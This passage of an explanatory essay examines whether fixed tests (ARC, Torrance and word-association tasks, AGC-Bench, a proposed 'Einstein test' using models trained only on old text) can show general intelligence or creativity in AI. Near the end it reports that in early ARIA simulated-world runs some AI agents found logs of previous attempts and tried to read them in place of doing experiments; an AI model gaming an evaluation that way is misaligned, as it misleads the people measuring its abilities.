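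Some critics probably do this, but others may simply learn that they were wrong to say a task requires intelligence. Hofstadter's change of mind about chess seems reasonable, since Deep Blue was a strong player with no general intelligence. People in 1995 would have made the same mistake if they assumed that only a generally intelligent system could write a good will or pass a bar exam. The accusation is fair when critics accept a test and then reject the result without learning anything new about how the system passed. ARC Prize did not do that if it warned from the start that a perfect score would not be enough.

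Companies may also have financial reasons to change the criteria for AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and since October 2025 an expert panel has had to verify any such claim. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. It suggests that a contractual threshold can reward delay and vague definitions even when the technology has not changed.

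On the third reading, the systems have become more general, and general intelligence comes in degrees. There is strong evidence for this. Deep Blue played only chess, whereas GPT-6 Astra can hold a conversation, solve research-level mathematics problems and learn unfamiliar games. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues to replace the single threshold with levels of performance and generality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it is so much better at some things than others.

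The first and third readings fit together well, because a series of imperfect tests can show that systems are becoming more general even if no single test shows that a system has reached general intelligence. The record therefore supports only a modest version of the test claim, that passing these tests did not establish general intelligence. It doesn't show that every possible test would fail in the same way. Most of the tests that machines have passed covered one kind of task, and when Hendrycks and colleagues published their much broader battery, GPT-5 scored far below full marks.

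### Chollet's rule for making new tests

When Chollet reported o3's score in December 2024, he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is his answer to the complaint that no test is ever enough.

Chollet's proposal is a rule for making new tests rather than a criterion. Designers look for something that is easy for people but hard for the best current system, and publish a test of that ability. When a later system passes, they look again. Each version can be a fixed test for the systems that come after it, but the rule doesn't specify in advance what the tasks will be, who has to search for them, or how long the search must last before everyone agrees that none are left. Emil Post's rule for creative sets always produces a missing number mechanically, but Chollet's depends on people's ingenuity, and he expects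 that one day they will fail to find new tasks.

The rule could wrongly pass or fail a system. Designers might run out of ideas while the system still had a real weakness, or they might keep finding odd puzzles that defeat a system far more capable than any person, much as optical illusions fool intelligent people. The rule also ignores tasks that are hard for people, so a system could satisfy it without ever making an important discovery.

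The search seems to be getting harder. It took five years for a model to score 87.5% on the first version of ARC, sixteen months for one to reach 90.4% on the second, and little more than five months for Astra to score 99.9% on the third. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Few ordinary people would find either easy, so the next test may have to depart from Chollet's rule.

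### Whether failing is better evidence than passing

Chollet's rule relies on failure because a system that can't do a task every generally intelligent system can do is not generally intelligent. A system that can do the task might be using a trick, so failing a test seems to be better evidence than passing it.

How much a test result should change the odds that a system is generally intelligent depends on the test's difficulty. The table uses invented pass rates for a generally intelligent system and a narrow one, and its last two columns show how much each result should change those odds.

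| | General system passes | Narrow system passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | 99% | 50% | 2 | 50 |
| Difficult exam | 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 |
| Famous unsolved problem | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 1.01 |

Failing the easy puzzle is strong evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, but passing it is only weak evidence that the machine has it. The reverse is true of the unsolved problem, because almost everyone fails it.

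These figures assume the system had a fair chance. If a bad harness ruins half the attempts that would have succeeded, failing the easy puzzle divides the odds by only about 1.5 instead of 50. Something like this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The official harness discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in finding such a fault, but ARC Prize's own two scores for Astra also show how much the harness matters.

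People don't get full marks on these games either, because the scoring penalises wasted moves. OpenAI estimates from the records of ARC Prize's human trials that the average tester would score 48%. If any score below 100% proved that a system lacked general intelligence, the same would be true of most people.

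## Standard tests of creative ability in people and in models

Unlike ARC, FrontierMath or a chess match, the fixed tests that psychologists have given people since the 1950s were designed to measure creativity. They are the strongest practical reply to the view that no fixed test can do so. Their designers test for a disposition, a lasting tendency to have ideas of a certain kind, rather than trying to specify a great idea in advance. Similarly, a driving examiner can learn a good deal about how a candidate will drive by watching him on a few streets, without knowing which roads he will use later.

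### Uses for a brick

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished two kinds of thinking. In convergent thinking, a person looks for the one right answer. For example, a test-taker might have to find the word that goes with "widow", "bite" and "monkey", where the only accepted answer is "spider". In divergent thinking, a person produces many different answers to an open question. In Guilford's Alternate Uses Task, for example, people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object, such as a brick.

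In the 1960s, E. Paul Torrance built the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking on Guilford's work, and they became the most widely used creativity tests. The verbal test includes questions about unusual uses for cardboard boxes and the consequences of improbable events. In the figural test, people finish incomplete drawings.

Suppose that a girl lists five uses for a brick: building a wall, building a barbecue, propping a door open, holding down papers, and grinding it up to make red paint. A scorer can give her four marks:

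- Fluency is the number of meaningful answers, which is 5.
- Flexibility is the number of categories they fall into. Here it is 3, if the scorer's categories are building, weights and pigments.
- Originality depends on how far her answers differ from those that an earlier sample of people commonly gave. The paint would probably earn credit and the wall would not.
- Elaboration is the amount of detail.

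The object, the time limit and the list of common answers are all fixed before the test begins. The scorer gives credit for answers that are not on that list, so a test of this kind can be specified in advance without anyone listing the good answers.

The scorer still has to decide whether an answer is meaningful and which category it belongs to, but trained scorers agree closely. In *The Impact of Emotional Intelligence on Domain-Specific Creativity*, two raters scored the uses people suggested for cardboard boxes, and their reliability was 0.97 for fluency, 0.93 for originality and 0.92 for flexibility, where 1 is perfect. Some researchers leave more to judgement. In *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, people had six minutes to list unusual uses for a pen, and three raters rated the originality of each use from 1 to 5.

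Scorers can agree closely on the marks for a test even if it does not measure creativity. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* points out that later versions of the Torrance tests dropped flexibility and added two criteria: how abstract people's titles for their drawings are, and how well people resist closing off an idea too early. It argues that unless psychologists can agree on the right criteria, using the tests means assuming an answer to the question they are supposed to settle.

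### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021, needs no human scorer. Test-takers try to list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, without using names or technical terms. In one study described in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, people took about two minutes on average.

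A program then looks up each word's vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it in a vast collection of text. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. The program compares two words with the cosine measure that Wang and colleagues used for journals, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score is

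100 × the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of words

Suppose someone gave only three words: "cat", "dog" and "treaty". If "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.8 and the other two pairs each have a similarity of 0.1, the distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score is 67. Replacing "dog" with "volcano" might make every similarity 0.1 and raise the score to 90. The standard version uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs.

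Every part of this scoring is fixed, so a program can mark 100,000 answer sheets without anyone reading them. People who do well on the task also tend to do well at thinking of alternate uses.

### Torrance's pupils, fifty years later

In 1958 Torrance began a study of pupils at Minneapolis schools to find out whether his test predicted what they went on to do. The list of studies accompanying Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues' *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement* includes follow-ups of 211 of them after 22 years, 99 after 40 and 60 after 50.

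*Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* reports that the pupils' scores for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration each correlated at between 0.20 and 0.29 with their creative achievements in personal life 50 years later. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would be none.) Their childhood IQ scores had a slight negative correlation with the same achievements. But *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* notes that the creativity scores did not predict publicly recognised achievement.

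It is impressive that an hour or two of childhood testing predicted anything fifty years later, but a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people, and 0.20 for 4%. The sample was also only 60 people, so the true correlation behind the 0.29 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.51, and the range for 0.20 includes zero.

The follow-ups suggest a way around the hindsight claim. Researchers had to wait half a century to find out whether the scores predicted anything, but if they do, an examiner can use the test on a new pupil without waiting, by relying on how earlier pupils turned out.

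The psychologist John Baer doubts that the scores mean much. In *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us* (Baer, 2011), which grew out of a debate where he argued one side, he objects that the adults reported their own achievements, partly by making lists. The test also asks for lists, so someone who has a lot to say to an examiner might do well on both without being especially creative. When Baer and two colleagues asked nine- and ten-year-olds how creative they were, the answers didn't match experts' ratings of what the children made.

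Baer also argues that creativity is more like expertise than general intelligence, so that being a creative poet does little to make someone a creative chemist. Torrance's own data give this view some support. In 1990 he reported a correlation of only 0.06 between his verbal and figural tests, although schools often treat either one as a measure of general creativity.

Baer wanted test scores compared with things people had actually made, and had done this himself with 50 eighth-graders. Their scores on one of Torrance's tasks correlated at 0.34 with the creativity of their stories, but at under 0.2 with the creativity of their poems, word problems and equations. Han later studied 109 people and found no relation in three kinds of work. Baer admits that both studies were too small to be conclusive.

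Larger reviews find a weak relationship. Kyung Hee Kim, who defended the Torrance tests in the debate with Baer, reported in 2008 that creative achievement had an average correlation of 0.22 with divergent thinking and 0.17 with IQ. Baer's complaint about self-reports applies to much of this evidence too. Of the 70 studies that Said-Metwaly and colleagues list, only two measured achievement by expert ratings, while most used questionnaires or checklists. Only 12 left any time between the test and the measurement of achievement, so most of the studies didn't test prediction.

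### Experts without a definition

Baer measured the creativity of his pupils' work with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. A researcher gives everyone the same task, such as making a collage from the same materials, then asks several experts in that kind of work to rate every product for creativity. The experts work separately and compare the products with one another. The researcher doesn't train them or define creativity, and they don't have to explain their ratings.

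If creativity were only a matter of personal taste, the experts' ratings would have little in common. In fact they usually agree well, with reliabilities typically above 0.7 and often above 0.8. But these figures describe the panel's average rating, which is more stable than any one expert's. If the typical correlation between two judges is r, the reliability of the average of k judges is approximately

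k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the ratings of ten judges had a typical pairwise correlation of only 0.3, the panel's reliability would be 3/3.7, or about 0.81. A second panel of ten would therefore produce much the same ranking, even though any two judges might disagree about many of the collages.

The technique provides good evidence that people can judge creativity reliably without a stated rule, although the experts might agree because they share a prejudice. Most studies also use modest products, such as children's collages and short poems, which don't challenge a field's standards as Impressionism did. Because the judges compare the products with one another, a high rating means only that a product was among the best in its group.

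### Language models take the tests

Language models did well on the Divergent Association Task early on. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people when it always chose its most probable next word.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, and its results were less favorable to the models. It compared answers from 100,000 people with 500 answers from each model, including models released as late as June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person, but none matched the average of the more creative half of people. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is higher than about 79% of all scores, so a model could beat three-quarters of people and still fall short of it.

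The models also repeated themselves. GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and a later version, GPT-4-turbo, "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%. The task doesn't penalise this repetition because it measures only how different the words are within one list. This omission matters little for people, who usually take the test once, but a model may give similar answers to millions of users. If creativity belongs to a program together with everything it has produced, as Guerzhoy argues, the scoring leaves out something essential.

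Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found a more basic problem with the Divergent Association Task, which rewards novelty but doesn't measure whether the words are appropriate to anything. They wrote a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary database, and when they scored the test with their preferred word vectors, no family of models did better than the program. Most families also scored higher when the researchers explicitly asked them to maximise their score. People find it hard to choose words at random, so the omission may do little harm when they take the test, but a program can easily exploit it.

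Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed a version in which the ten words must still differ from one another, but each must also be related to a given cue word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave answers such as "fragmentation", "coalition" and "whole". A random list fails this test because its words are unrelated to the cue. Smaller model families often did best, while the more advanced ones kept closer to the cue and produced less varied words.

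Larger models seem to do better on the original task, but the gains shrink as models grow. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, found this pattern across 35 models, and found it again when the models wrote film synopses. A ranking of models by creativity would therefore depend on whether the examiner chose the original task or the version with a cue as the fixed test. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) similarly describes the studies that compare people and models as contradictory, and suggests that differences in method are the likely reason.

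### Seventy-eight data sets

Beaty and colleagues built AGC-Bench, released in July 2026, from many existing benchmarks so that the result would depend less on any one task. They searched for papers from 2018 to 2025 and found 3,101 candidates. A language model screened the abstracts, another checked whether the data or code was public, and graduate students reviewed what was left, which produced 497 different benchmarks. The team removed those that were irrelevant or hard to run, converted 159 into a common format, and used 78, of which 67 were text-only and 11 also involved images.

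The tasks vary widely. In one, a model has to open a jammed metal desk drawer with objects that include pyjamas, a paint roller and an ice cube tray. In others, it has to come up with a metaphor, a story, or a witty observation of the kind people have in the shower. For 58 of the 78 data sets, the main score comes from a formula. Some of these formulas check for an exact match with a stored answer or measure how many words overlap with one. Such scoring works for a riddle, but it could mark down a good answer that nobody anticipated.

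Beaty and colleagues found a single creativity factor using the 67 text data sets. They averaged each model's results into six scores, for brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in these scores (4.89 out of 6, with each score's variance set to 1). If the six scores had been unrelated, no factor would have accounted for much more than a sixth of the variance.

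A model that does well on one kind of creative task therefore usually does well on the others. This may reflect general ability rather than creativity, because better models tend to be better at nearly everything. The overall creativity score correlated at 0.55 with a test of unfamiliar letter puzzles, 0.62 with a test of general knowledge, and 0.77 with a broad index of model ability. When the researchers removed the part of the scores that the letter puzzles could predict, one factor still explained 76.8% of what remained, which is reasonable evidence that the factor is more than skill at such puzzles. But they did not report the same check with the broad index, whose correlation was much higher, so some or most of the factor could still be general ability.

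They also tested whether instructions change the scores. They gave 18 models five tasks twice, once telling them to "be creative" and once telling them to "be effective". Scores were higher with "be creative" by 1.4 times the standard deviation of the differences between the two conditions. When they switched on step-by-step reasoning in ten models, the corresponding figure was only 0.34.

Beaty and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure creativity rather than reasoning. The comparison partly supports them, but the five tasks were scored on novelty and diversity, which is roughly what a model would aim for if told to be creative. Telling a model to be effective might also have made its answers more ordinary, and without a neutral instruction nobody can tell how much of the difference came from that. An examiner therefore has to fix the wording of the instructions before comparing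 models with one another or with people.

On these five tasks, the best person still narrowly beat the best model, Kimi K2. Both interpreted "brick" as an obsolete phone. The person suggested using it to show one's parents why they couldn't activate an old handset, and the model suggested using it as a "dumb-phone" for holidays away from screens.

The rankings also changed considerably between the five tasks and the full benchmark. Among 80 models tested on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th on the full benchmark to last on the five tasks, while the small model Ministral 8B rose from 69th to 3rd. A single factor can describe models well on average but describe a particular model poorly.

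### Models that mark creative work

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to judge creative work. AGC-Bench uses model judges for 19 of its data sets. Agreement between these judges depends on the task, with correlations between pairs as high as 0.88 on one set of long creative pieces and as low as 0.30 on the shower thoughts.

Beaty and colleagues compared model judges with people using 718 short stories from an earlier study. Human raters and a GPT model had already scored the stories, and the researchers added scores from AGC-Judge, a model they had trained to rate creativity. The table gives the average creativity rating out of 5.

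| Who wrote the stories | Stories | Human raters | GPT judge | AGC-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3 | 298 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4 | 120 | 2.94 | 3.92 | 2.98 |

Human raters found GPT-4's stories and people's stories equally creative. The GPT judge rated GPT-4's stories 0.83 points higher than people's, and AGC-Judge rated them 0.51 points higher. Across all the stories, each judge's ratings correlated at about 0.65 with the human ratings. That might be good enough for a rough ranking of stories from one source, but it would be risky to use either judge to decide whether models are more creative than people.

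The bias doesn't seem to be only about style. When the researchers had a model rewrite 50 answers to the five tasks, making the human ones more polished and the models' more casual while keeping the ideas, AGC-Judge's marks barely changed. Telling the judge about the bias and who had written each answer reduced the models' advantage by roughly a third. Agreement with experts may be even worse. Beaty and colleagues cite a large 2025 study of marketing ideas by Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, in which model judges agreed poorly with human experts.

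### From a high score to an achievement

Even a perfectly marked test would not establish what a model's score predicts. The evidence that divergent thinking correlates with creative achievement comes from people, and a correlation found in one population may not hold in another. For instance, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but it hardly predicts reading ability among adults.

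People who think of many uses for a brick may also do more creative work because both depend on searching memory widely and making unusual connections. A language model may have learned to do well on the test in some other way. Psychologists have published questions about bricks and paper clips, along with people's answers, for decades, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues warn that chatbots may draw on this material. AGC-Bench faces the same risk because the team could include only benchmarks whose data or code was public. Developers could also deliberately train models on such tasks, which would raise scores faster than ability, as Goodhart's law predicts.

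The tests also leave out most of what a discovery requires. Guilford treated divergent thinking as one part of creativity, and it mainly concerns producing ideas. A scientist also has to choose a problem worth solving, recognise which of her ideas is promising, and spend months or years finding out whether it works. In the Stanford experiment, the model's research ideas looked more novel than people's until researchers carried them out. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that transformational creativity remains harder to assess.

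The scores may still be meaningful for models, but to find out, researchers would have to do what Torrance tried to do for children and compare the scores of many models with what those models later achieve. Beaty and colleagues compared their scores with other tests and with human ratings, but not with discoveries. The comparison need not take fifty years, since researchers can set a model to work on open problems the day after it takes the test. But few models have made a discovery. If 2 of 83 models had done so, those two would probably also be among the best at reasoning and among those that used the most computing power, so it would be very hard to tell whether creativity explained their discoveries.

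## Using past discoveries as the answer key

Several researchers have proposed testing AI systems on old discoveries instead of waiting for new ones. An examiner would train a system only on what people knew before a great discovery, then see whether the system makes it again. She could write the answer key today because the discovery is already known. She would also be unlikely to overlook an important idea, as botanists did with Mendel's, because she already knows which idea mattered.

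### The Einstein test

In January 2025, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld set out a detailed procedure in *The Einstein Test*. They want to use ideas that were absent from everything people had written before and that changed human affairs afterwards, such as relativity and calculus. They leave out lucky finds, such as penicillin, and anything people found by exhaustive search. (They put the periodic table in the second group, which seems unfair to Mendeleev, who left gaps for unknown elements and predicted their properties.)

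A committee of historians of science, AI researchers and experts in the relevant field runs the test:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it, and the committee checks the training procedure for bias.
2. The committee reveals which discovery it has chosen. The developers may not adjust the system to suit it.
3. The committee supplies a data set containing everything people knew before the discovery and nothing from after it.
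4. The system trains on these data and can return to them during the test.
5. The committee gives the system questions that were open at the time. The wording must not suggest the answer, or even that there is one.
6. A separate team answers the system's requests for experimental results. It supplies any result that people of the time could have obtained at reasonable cost. If an experiment needs later equipment, the system has to invent the equipment first.

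The system works until it gives an answer or decides that it can't find one. It passes if its ideas include the historical discovery or are formally equivalent to it. Two theories can be equivalent without looking alike. Heisenberg's 1925 version of quantum mechanics looked very different from Schrödinger's 1926 version, but Schrödinger soon showed that they had the same mathematical content.

Benrimoh and colleagues chose physics and mathematics because it is easier in those fields to prove that a system's result is equivalent to a past discovery. A system trained on paintings up to 1860 might invent a style as good as Impressionism but nothing like it, and no calculation could show that the two styles were equally good.

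In a second phase, systems that passed would train on all current knowledge and work on unsolved problems. They would start with mathematics and physics, where people can verify the answers, and then move on to medical and political problems that may have several good solutions.

### Hassabis's version

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a simpler test. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his proposal to train a model with a cut-off of "something like 1911" and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought today's systems clearly could not, and NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that he also said at the summit that AGI had not yet arrived. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, he restated the idea at a Google conference in May, using special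 relativity and a cut-off before 1905.

According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was a rare exception, so passing the Einstein test would show superintelligence rather than AGI. Benrimoh and colleagues also offer their test as a sign of superintelligence. Their test would be far too strict as a requirement for AGI, because nearly everyone would fail it.

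The cut-off year matters a great deal. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, so that someone in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. A corpus that ended in 1911 would include it. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models cannot invent a premise like this one. But he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. If he is right, a 1911 cut-off would not test the hardest step, and a 1906 cut-off would be better.

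### Models trained only on old text

Developers have begun to build models that could take such a test. The table gives each model's size in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 90 gigabytes published in London from 1800 |
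| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers |
| History LLMs (largest) | 1913 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens of newspapers, books, letters and government documents |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | Historical text |
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion tokens of books from 1880 on |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law |

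These details come from Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the model card for *GPT-1905*, a summary of *History LLMs*, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), and The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

Most of the recorded trials did not involve discovery. Hayk Grigorian, a student in Pennsylvania, asked TimeCapsuleLLM to continue a sentence about the year 1834, and it described street protests in London and mentioned Lord Palmerston. Researchers asked GPT-1914 to continue passages from old books, and it imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say they hope such models will help people understand AI in general. When someone asked talkie about the year 2026, it described steamships that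 took ten days to travel between London and New York, and it called a second world war unlikely.

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis directly attempted discovery with GPT-1900. Hla trained the model further on physics texts and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that receives evidence of effects such as radioactive decay, or light knocking electrons out of metal, and has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics can't explain them. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. Explaining why an old theory fails is a step towards proposing a new one, but falls short of it. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that the project tried and failed to discover relativity and quantum physics. No published attempt with a model of this kind has reproduced a major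 discovery.

This failure is weak evidence about language models in general, because these models are small and were trained on little text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as GPT-1900 had. Much of the old text is also in poor condition. The developers of talkie found that, with the same computing power, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

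The models do poorly even on questions about the past. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Part of the trouble may be putting answers into words, since talkie's base version did best when the researchers scored only which of several answers a model gave the highest probability.

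### Later knowledge in the training text

Later text can get into a historical training set because a book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, or a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Talkie's developers used a program to filter out later text, but the model still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. GPT-1900 had the same problem. According to the card for a later model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", so Hla trained another on more strictly selected sources.

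Developers can check for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts text from before and after its cut-off. TypewriterLM uses 1.235 bits to encode each byte (roughly one letter) of earlier text and 1.604 for later text, or 30% more. The difference for talkie is 41%. Talkie's developers also tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and found that its prediction error rose sharply for events after 1930.

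These averages show that a model was not trained on most later text. But a few stray pages about relativity in its training data could ruin the test while barely changing the averages.

Later knowledge can also enter a model after its main training. Developers used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers while training it to follow instructions. This is harmless for conversation, but a judge trained on modern physics might reward answers that happen to point towards modern theories.

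### Clues from people who know the answer

An examiner can give the answer away in her questions even if the corpus is perfectly clean. Benrimoh and colleagues do this by accident when they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, as an example of a suitable question before special relativity. Nobody in 1904 was trying to explain time dilation, because nobody had observed it. Einstein predicted it from his theory, and physicists first measured it in 1938.

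GPT-1900's training gave away less, but it still included hints about which experiments the old physics could not explain. Physicists in 1900 had no such list, only many unsolved puzzles, most of which would not require a revolution. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers explained it with a new planet and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which did not exist. Zahavy uses this case to argue that a system trained to reduce errors would have added the planet instead of changing the theory of gravity. An examiner who asks for a new theory of gravity has already revealed that a new planet is not the answer.

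Finding the question may be the most important part of a discovery. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that great scientists differ from good students in asking the right questions and challenging what they have learned. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI producing the first two and put a question mark beside the third. They think the critical missing skill is posing the right questions or inventing the right principles. The Einstein test would hardly measure this skill, because historians supply the questions.

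Someone who knows the answer can also help by choosing among the outputs. If developers ran a thousand copies of a system and a physicist picked the answer closest to relativity, the result would depend largely on the physicist's knowledge. The Einstein test avoids this by requiring the system to decide for itself when it has finished.

Two other kinds of test avoid the need for old text. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) gives modern models landmark discoveries as puzzles with the technical terms removed, although a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, puts models in simulated worlds and asks them to find the hidden rules. Nobody has written about these worlds, so the training text can't contain the answers. In early runs, however, some AI agents found logs from previous attempts and tried to read those instead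 of doing experiments.

### What Archimedes could not have known

A system may also fail because the evidence it needed did not exist yet. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, asks why Archimedes did not discover relativity. He had no algebraic notation, no calculus and no accurate record of the planets' movements. As an illustration, Luuk divides the route from prehistoric knowledge to relativity into 1,000 steps and puts Archimedes at about step 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. It would be absurd to conclude from this that Archimedes was less intelligent than a modern physics student.

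Newton's law of gravity shows how much can depend on the cut-off. A planet that moves in a circle of radius r and takes a time T to go round has an acceleration of

4π²r / T²

Kepler found in 1619 that the square of a planet's orbital period, T², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, r³. In 1673 Christiaan Huygens published the rule for circular motion, which makes the acceleration proportional to r/T². Replacing T² with r³ gives r/r³, or 1/r², so the sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance. A system with a cut-off in 1675 could derive this one part of Newton's theory in two lines of algebra, while one with a cut-off in 1600 would have neither fact. The same system might therefore pass the test with the later cut-off and fail it with the earlier one.

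*Why Einstein (Had I been born in 1844!)?* argues that a young person in the 1860s could have reached both of Einstein's theories of relativity by thought alone, without any experiment that challenged existing physics. This claim is hard to assess because its author already knew where the reasoning had to end. The essay also admits that pure thought has seldom led to scientific discoveries, and names general relativity as the one exception.

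The examiner can allow for missing evidence by comparing several systems that have the same knowledge and computing budget. Luuk proposes a score for this. Each system lists its k best hypotheses in order, and

score = (w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here a is 1 for a hypothesis that experiments support and 0 for any other, and the weights w never increase down the list. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the task is to explain Mercury's orbit. One system suggests a hidden planet, then dust near the sun, then curved space and time, and scores 1/6. Another puts curved space and time first and scores 3/6. If the second system kept its lead over many such tasks, Luuk would call it more intelligent in that field. If both scored zero, the examiner could not tell whether the systems lacked ability or evidence.

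### A different theory with the same predictions

Unlike Luuk's score, which rewards agreement with experiments, the Einstein test rewards agreement with the historical discovery. This difference matters when there is more than one good theory, as there was in 1905.

Physicists then believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves along arms at right angles, and compared their travel times. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v, a round trip along an arm of length L should take

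- (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) in the direction of the Earth's motion, where c is the speed of light;
- (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) at right angles to it.

Light's round trip along the first arm should take slightly longer, but Michelson and Morley did not find this difference. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether become shorter in the direction of travel. If the first arm shrinks to L√(1 − v²/c²), the two times are equal.

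By 1904 Lorentz had developed a theory whose equations, after some corrections by Henri Poincaré, are the same as those of special relativity. Einstein's major change was to drop the ether. A committee that asked only for equivalent equations might therefore pass a system that had only corrected a paper in its training text. If the committee also required the system to drop the ether, it would reject a theory that no experiment could distinguish from Einstein's.

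General relativity is easier to mark, because the examiner can use measurements that physicists made after the cut-off. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory gave about 1.7, and astronomers' measurements in 1919 were much closer to the larger figure. An examiner could ask the system how much the starlight bends and give credit for any theory that predicts the correct amount. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest something similar as a measure of how close a system has come. Marking this way would also remove some of the unfairness to rival theories, although a theory about a different question would still get no marks.

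### What a pass would show

In *The Einstein Test*, the newsletter writer novawritesforall objects that even if a system with a clean corpus produced general relativity, the right equations would not show how it found them. Einstein spent years on false starts and learned the mathematics he needed from his friend Marcel Grossmann, while a lookup table could give the same equations without any understanding.

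This is Block's argument again, but it is weaker here because somebody has to put the answer into a lookup table, and the dated corpus is meant to ensure that nobody has. The system might still have found the equations by a method very unlike Einstein's, but that would matter much more for judging whether it understood them than for judging whether it could make discoveries.

A pass would therefore be strong evidence of psychological creativity, since the theory would be new to the system. It would not be historical creativity, because Einstein got there first. It would support a prediction that the same kind of system could produce ideas that are new to everyone, but there are several reasons to be careful with that prediction:

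- The examiner chose a question that she knew had an answer within reach of the evidence. Nobody knows this about dark matter or quantum gravity.
- Other people were close to some of these discoveries, as Lorentz and Poincaré were to special relativity, so a pass may require less than the reputation of the discovery suggests.
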